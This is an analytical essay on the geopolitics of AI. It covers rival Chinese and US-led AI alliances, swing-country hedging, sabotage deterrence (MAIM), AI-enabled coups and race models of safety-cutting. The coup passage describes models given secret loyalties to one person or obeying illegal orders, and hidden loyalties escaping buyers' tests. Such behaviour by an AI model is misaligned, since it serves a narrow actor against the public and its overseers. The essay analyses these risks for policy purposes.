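China's Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU was among the first signatories. Iran joined in August. By November, China's Foreign Ministry put membership at 38 and said the organisation would focus on practical help for poorer countries, 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

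WAICO is new, but China was already helping other countries with AI. It has funded projects that use AI through grants or loans in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to a count by the research lab AidData cited in Business Standard.

The two memberships look roughly as Walt would expect. Japan, South Korea, India and Australia, which all worry about China's armed forces, have joined Washington's group, while Russia and Iran, which are under American sanctions, have joined Beijing's. But Japan, South Korea and Australia became American allies decades before anyone worried about AI chips, so AI may have had little to do with their choice. Vietnam fits poorly. It has a long-running territorial dispute with China, yet The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* lists it among WAICO's members. Signing up requires very little of a government, so membership in either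 group is weak evidence of whom a country would support in a crisis.

### Kazakhstan joins both

On 25 June 2026 Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, an American-led AI initiative. Three weeks later it became a founding member of WAICO, a Chinese-led one. The next day its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sat beside Xi Jinping at the Shanghai conference and spoke second, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

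Kazakhstan earns about half its export income from oil and wants AI to become a new export industry. Most of the hardware it needs for this has to come from America. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. It plans a $10 billion "Data Center Valley" with 100,000 processors, the minimum for one of the EU's large gigafactories. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published.

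China is Kazakhstan's neighbour and a major investor there. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Membership of WAICO also offers Kazakhstan a say in rules that others would otherwise set for it.

In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that Washington was preparing to exclude countries that joined both sides. The report was based on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. Under the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative" initiatives whose demands clash with Washington's. The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Two months earlier, Helberg had praised Pax Silica for being "very flexible".

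The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. But the department later took much the same position in public, telling Business Standard that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. That wording could allow a country to join WAICO if it then did little there. In late November The Standard still described Kazakhstan as straddling both groups, so Washington had apparently not carried out its threat.

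### Two blocs, or many hedgers?

The Standard explains why its own comparison of the groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact fails. NATO members have promised to defend one another, while Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke in favour of practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Singapore is also considering joining WAICO.

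China has also tried to recruit from the other side. It invited the European Commission to join Waico, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, and its ambassador in Washington invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

The world may still be bipolar in AI, since only the United States and China can build models near the frontier on a large scale. Other countries seem to be hedging more than choosing a side, which means they keep ties with both to limit the damage if either turns hostile. Saudi Arabia's Humain has a deal for Nvidia chips and in September launched a platform built on a Chinese open model. Japan is a close American ally, but a Japanese professor told Business Standard that Japan would not reject cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Mari Pangestu, a senior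 economic adviser in Indonesia, said, "We should be able to be part of both."

Hedging can also bring a country better offers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks "swing countries" have power because Beijing has to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has one. Kazakhstan and Indonesia have minerals that both sides want, and Kazakhstan also has cheap electricity. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard, so the United States has good reason to look for other suppliers.

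How much a country can demand depends on whether its threat to leave is believable. Suppose American chips and models are worth 10 a year to a hypothetical country, Southland, and Chinese loans and open models are worth 4. Southland gets 14 if it can have both. If Washington makes it choose, it will take the 10, and Washington doesn't need to offer anything extra because everyone knows Southland would lose by leaving. Now suppose open models improve until they meet most of Southland's needs, and each side's offer is worth 7. Southland could then plausibly choose either, so Washington and Beijing would each have to offer something extra.

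The swing countries' leverage therefore depends heavily on how close Chinese open models stay to the frontier, and on how much a country needs hardware that China cannot supply. Kazakhstan needs a lot of it. Stanford FSI adds that leverage may weaken with use, because withholding a mineral even once gives customers a reason to find another supplier.

Joining the stronger side has not guaranteed good treatment either. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the US Commerce Department put it among five countries that now need chip licences because chips might be diverted to China. Three of the other four, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, are members of WAICO. Governments deciding whether to give up their Chinese ties are likely to notice how Singapore was treated.

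### Could middle powers build a third stack?

Some middle powers would like to depend on neither superpower. Stanford FSI discusses an organised "third stack" of open models, varied hardware and common standards that could replace the American and Chinese stacks.

The Brookings paper *Middle power AI agency* proposes a more limited arrangement, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each country kept control of its own applications. The countries would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs.

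Together these countries make the lithography machines, wafers and most of the high-bandwidth memory that American AI companies need, and their factories hold decades of industrial data. They are also large customers. Public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1 percent of that to the joint effort, it would receive €20 billion of orders a year, twice the total public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories. But most public spending goes on things like roads and medicines, so even 1 percent would be ambitious.

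Cooperation may fail even if everyone would gain from it. Suppose five countries can each put $10 billion into a shared model, and every dollar spent produces two dollars of benefits, divided equally among the five. If all of them pay, each receives $20 billion, a net gain of $10 billion. If one refuses, the others' $40 billion produces $80 billion of benefits, or $16 billion for each of the five. The country that refused gains $16 billion, while each of the four that paid gains only $6 billion. Every government therefore has a reason to let the others pay.

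Brookings would prevent free-riding by giving access only to countries that contribute. That works for computing time and purchasing contracts, but it wouldn't work for a model with open weights, since anyone could download it. Governments are already tempted to spend nothing because they can use free Chinese models.

Europe's joint industrial projects have both succeeded and failed. Airbus, a success, had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, the failed attempt at a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one organisation had to deliver. Brookings estimates that a serious effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national sources could provide tens of billions.

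The United States would probably resist too. Brookings expects it might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, restrict semiconductor imports or use its security ties to discourage members. The draft letter's objection to "duplicative" initiatives doesn't mention China, so it could also apply to a group of allies. Stanford FSI thinks Washington would have an incentive to make deals with individual countries. South Korea, for example, might value a US offer of guaranteed chips more than its share of an unfinished European project.

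Brookings says Europe, Japan and South Korea shouldn't use their chokepoints to put pressure on Washington, because that would invite a confrontation. But their importance as suppliers restrains Washington only if Washington thinks they might withhold supplies. If they ruled that out, they would give up most of their protection against the retaliation Brookings predicts.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, because they think no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Such a coalition would be easier to organise than one without the United States and would have far more compute. But the other members would still depend on the United States as a supplier, and many of them want to reduce that dependence.

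### Balancing by sabotage

A state can also stop a rival from dominating by sabotaging its AI project, which requires neither allies nor catching up. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper predicts that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that each state will hold back because it knows this.

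Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, rivals could sabotage a leader's attempt to build superintelligence. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Rivals have reason to act because a leader that controls superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage over them, and everyone may suffer if the leader loses control of it. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the poisoning of models and attacks on the chip supply chain.

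An alliance takes years to form, while sabotage by cyberattack or missile strike could take days once a government has prepared it. But the threat of sabotage will deter anyone only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, stop it and keep the conflict from escalating.

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are running models for customers or training a superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

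Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a rival makes a real bid for dominance. Spies detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 percent

A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make their projects more visible to each other, partly through inspections that AI systems could carry out without exposing trade secrets. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent, 79 percent of alarms would be real. Rivals would still have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Using AI to improve AI could hardly be the threshold, because every leading company now does it routinely.

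Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that data centres are vulnerable, but a much larger programme spread over many sites would be harder to stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal for RAND. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other without nuclear weapons.

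Recent growth rates support part of that criticism, because at those rates destroying half of the leader's compute would set it back only about three and a quarter months. Iran's nuclear programme is a precedent. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. To cause a longer delay, sabotage would have to be repeated or hit something that takes years to rebuild, such as the chip factories in Taiwan. But three months could be enough if the follower needs only a few months to catch up. The delay would achieve less if AI had already begun to speed up its own development.

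**Controlling escalation.** Attacks on a nuclear power's most valuable industry could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance which steps they would take, and to build data centres away from cities. It is mildly reassuring that Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine hit some of its nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Communication between Washington and Beijing is less reassuring. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency system for telling each other about serious AI incidents. It was still not working in mid-November, and VOA reports that officials relied largely on direct contact between senior figures. A government whose training run was failing might have no quick way to learn whether the cause was an attack or a software fault.

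*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two further problems with deterrence. It works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it, and there is always a chance that one of them missed the message. It is also likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware a dangerous project needs. If algorithms alone make compute three times as effective each year, then in a little over two years a project that now needs a million H100-equivalents would fit into a site the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Rivals would then have many more places to watch.

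Supporters answer that the alternatives are also dangerous. Even *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race increases the risk of escalation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the bid for total dominance is what coerces everyone else. That may justify the threat morally, but it does little to make it credible. A better reply to doubts about credibility is that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a bid for dominance might hesitate over even a one-in-five chance of losing the data centres, especially if it could get most of the economic benefits of AI without making the bid.

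MAIM would also protect states very unequally. The United States and China could threaten each other, and perhaps Russia could threaten both, but Kazakhstan or Brazil could not. Nor would it limit the everyday power that comes from selling chips and models, since no rival would bomb an American data centre because the United States had refused someone an export licence.

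## Which is more dangerous, concentrated or distributed AI power?

Sabotaging a rival's AI project could start a war, so a government would do it only if it feared the rival's dominance even more. But a world without a dominant power is also dangerous, because many states, companies and criminals could hold powerful AI and compete over it. Each fear assumes a series of steps, some much less plausible than others.

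### What counts as extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for such concentration. AI has to give one actor or a small group great economic, political or military power, or great power over what people believe. The holder has to use that power to severely disempower most people. The result has to become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

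Today's concentration falls well short of this. Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, but it hasn't disempowered most people. The US government's order against two Anthropic models that June was a striking use of power, but the government lifted it after 18 days.

Entrenchment is the hardest condition to meet, because even dictators eventually die, and they have needed generals, officials and workers to rule. Stead and Hobbs list several ways AI could remove such limits. If machines did most of the work and fighting, people could no longer win concessions by refusing to work or fight. A self-reinforcing lead could stop foreign rivals from challenging a ruler, and AI systems could keep enforcing the ruler's values after the ruler's death.

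### Seizure of power by a small group

A coup normally needs many people's cooperation, since soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to pass on orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need in three ways. A head of state could deploy military AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the government later uses. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and persuasion.

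An AI system's loyalty to one person matters only once an army has handed much of its fighting to machines, and armies have often resisted technologies that threaten their officers' careers. A secret loyalty would also have to go undetected in the buyer's tests, though these offer less protection if the buyer depends on the developer's engineers to understand the model.

Exclusive access to a model seems the most plausible route to a coup in the near term. A coup can succeed in days, so a lead of a few months would be enough, and the encryption findings of 2026 stayed secret for months. However, nobody has shown that a model could help a small group overcome a working army and police force.

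*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some of the techniques that keep AI under human control also make it easier to misuse. An AI that always follows orders would obey a coup leader. One trained to refuse illegal orders could help stop a coup, as soldiers can by refusing to fire, but the company that trained it would then have some power over the army. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's Claude for much this reason.

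### Domination, shared failures and uncorrected mistakes

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a state might make a temporary lead permanent by buying up scarce minerals before others saw their importance, or by covering parts of the high seas with solar farms. Even a democracy might do this. An elected American government could dominate the world while still answering to American voters, but people outside the United States, about 96 percent of humanity, would have no vote.

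Dependence on a few AI systems is dangerous even if their owners mean well. Suppose three hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all three fail on the same day is one in a million. If the hospitals share one system, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of hospital outages is the same in both cases, but with separate systems a patient can nearly always go to another hospital. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world.

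Having many owners doesn't always prevent widespread failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that failures may become correlated when institutions share models or infrastructure. Several national models in Asia are modified versions of the same Chinese models, so a flaw in the originals could affect them all. A single system might also fail less often if its owner could afford better engineers.

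A dominant power would also have fewer outsiders to correct its mistakes. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Foreign biologists continued to do sound work in genetics, which Soviet biologists could draw on when they returned to the field in the 1960s. AI development already benefits from such outside correction. Amazon's researchers, rather than Anthropic's own, found the way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model.

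### Misuse by many actors

The danger of misuse grows with the number of people who could cause a disaster. Suppose each holder of a dangerous AI system has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 0.5 percent with five holders and over 99 percent with 5,000.

Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause serious harm, because one motivated person might do with it what once took a team of experts and a large budget. The worst fear is an engineered pathogen. Without substantial defences, a single release could kill most people on Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

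Having a model brings someone much closer to causing a disaster with a cyber attack than with a disease. Software can attack other software directly, while someone trying to spread a disease still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The 0.1 percent in the example could therefore be far too high for most people who download a model, but a few thousand capable and malicious people would be enough for a disaster.

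### The race model

AI developers might also cause a disaster without meaning to, by neglecting safety in order to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

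The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's safety matters. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for that team as a disaster.

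Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 on average, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its average payoff by 0.005. The team still gains overall, and its rival has the same reason to cut safety.

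Both teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each could have expected 0.5. With n teams, the general result is:

chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

If this comes out below zero, the teams choose complete safety and there is no risk. The formulas for better-informed teams are more complicated. With µ at 1, the chances of disaster are:

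| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33 percent | 63 percent | 53 percent |

The risk is higher when teams know their own or each other's capabilities, because they can tell when cutting safety will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team's capabilities are public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is the most dangerous.

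This is an argument for a large lead, but it matters whose lead it is. If American companies were two years ahead of China, they could in principle slow down and be more careful. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be only months apart, so each might keep cutting back on safety to beat the other two.

More teams don't always raise the risk. If capability matters far more than cutting corners (µ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.7 percent at an enmity of 1. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with three teams a weak one is less likely to win.

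### What drives the result

The model's results depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by cutting safety. In the first example, doubling µ to 2 removes the risk. Real safety work may slow a team less than the model assumes, since customers also want AI that behaves reliably.

Enmity matters just as much. At the signing of an AI accord in September 2026, President Trump said, "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A government that believes this has an enmity close to 1. So far, second place has been valuable, since companies a few months behind the leader still attract millions of users. It would be much less valuable if the leader's AI began to improve itself faster than competitors could improve theirs.

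*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. A company that expected to bear most of the damage, perhaps through lawsuits, would have more reason to be careful. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the damage is shared, and fear of coming second keeps players racing however large the catastrophe is. If a rival will go ahead anyway, a player that holds back loses the prize and may suffer the disaster too.

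*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race over time. Three laboratories divide their compute between customers, safety and research on more capable AI. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule limited all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. Gan attributes roughly two-thirds of the difference to the contest for first place, and the rest to the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates.

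These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose to go that fast. The direction of the results is more informative than their size. Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, and a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would.

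But Gan also finds a case in which spreading AI ends the race. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, open-weight releases are delayed and leave out much of the research, so they have only part of this effect.

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player game, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, the greatest danger may come from the company in second or third place. But companies may behave differently because they have regulators, customers and safety staff, which the players did not.

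### Agreements and war

An agreement to slow AI development gets harder to reach as more parties have to sign it. If each party independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all accept is 81 percent with two parties but only 35 percent with ten. Each extra party also adds sites to inspect. At present, an agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development, and inspectors could trace new chips through TSMC and the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. But nobody could sign on behalf of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

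Some supporters of racing think an agreement is hopeless even between two states. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* replies that racing makes the other state more likely to race, so neither can treat the other's choice as fixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into racing by racing itself.

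A race could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI, so two sides could each go to war expecting to win. A state that thought it was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. It might also fear that a rival's AI would soon find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

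The risk of war comes from changes in the balance of power, and one state's rise to dominance would be the biggest change. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent soon would have a reason to strike before that happened. People often count the risk of war against distributed power because a single dominant state would have nobody left to fight, but this overlooks the period before that state becomes dominant.

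### What 272 experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts rated severity from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

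| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 percent | 12 percent |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0 percent | 11 percent |

Power centralisation ranked fourth by severity, but the top four risks were nearly tied. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent included. Their answers therefore don't show whether concentrated or distributed power is more dangerous.

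The experts do seem to think competitive races are easier to fix. By their estimates, precautions cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues caution that some risks may fall further only because they start higher, but that can't explain this difference, since the risk from competition started lower. One expert's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to profit from it.

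Some features of the study probably make the dangers look bigger than they are. Experts rated only risks in their own field, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The study also counts both losses of $100 billion and permanent dictatorship as catastrophes, though the losses are far less serious. Its category of power centralisation includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, a much milder problem than a coup.

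### Does accountability matter more than numbers?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe. In their view, safety depends on whether those who hold power are accountable and whether others can contest their decisions. A national laboratory overseen by courts, inspectors and an elected parliament might be safer than ten secretive companies, but ten companies that publish their safety tests might be safer than a laboratory that reports only to a president.

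Whether AI power is accountable is a better test of danger than how many hold it, but accountability depends partly on how power is distributed. A court can restrain a president only if soldiers and officials would obey the court. If the president's AI did their jobs, the court would have nobody to enforce its rulings. Accountability can also fail when power is spread too widely, because nobody can hold a person responsible for what they do anonymously with a downloaded model.

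The best distribution of AI power probably differs from one capability to another. Few people have a good reason to design viruses, so restricting that capability removes many potential attackers and hinders little legitimate work. Restricting help with medicine, law or farming, which almost everyone can benefit from, would give the owners of AI systems power over everybody else. A government could therefore limit a few dangerous capabilities and leave the rest open, but whoever decided which ones were dangerous could misuse that authority.

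### Middle courses

A coalition of democracies could try to jointly hold the lead in AI, with data centres and chip factories spread among its members. This would lower the danger of domination by one state, because the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, or South Korea memory chips, from a member that tried to take control. But it would also raise the danger of a more intense race with China, and perhaps of war. In the race model, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities run a 33 percent risk of disaster. If two of them merge and enmity stays the same, the risk disappears. If the merger frightens the third team enough to raise enmity to 1, the risk rises to 50 percent. The United States also has so much of the world's compute that it might dominate the coalition.

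An international project could end the race by bringing the United States, China and others into one laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But whoever gained control of that laboratory would control the only frontier AI, and the laboratory would have no competitor to notice its mistakes. The project would also be hard to start. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but intended to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. China would face a similar choice if it had to stop its AI projects before it could be sure that the United States had stopped.

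Developers could delay a model's general release so that defenders get a new capability first, as Anthropic did when it gave its Mythos model to a few dozen trusted organisations. This lowers the danger of misuse but gives the selected organisations exclusive access in the meantime, which Davidson and his co-authors describe as one of the conditions for a coup. The delay also stops being useful once a competitor releases something similar. Half a year may be enough to repair important software, but it isn't long enough to stockpile protective equipment or install germ-killing ultraviolet lights in public buildings, so a short delay would help much less against engineered diseases.

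Checks inside the leading state would make a seizure of power harder. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect it for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. But these checks could slow the state down, and a government that feared a close rival might abandon them when they mattered most.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding agreement that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a limited step in this direction. It commits them to outside audits, board oversight, monitoring of their models, and internal checks of their safeguards by a dedicated team. Leaders from Amazon and Microsoft attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord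 sets up no common auditor or methods, so each company can choose its own, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast any company can move. Audits could still catch a badly protected model or a hidden loyalty. But all four layers of the accord check the companies, not the president. Foreign governments, which have the most to fear from American domination, have no role in the audits.
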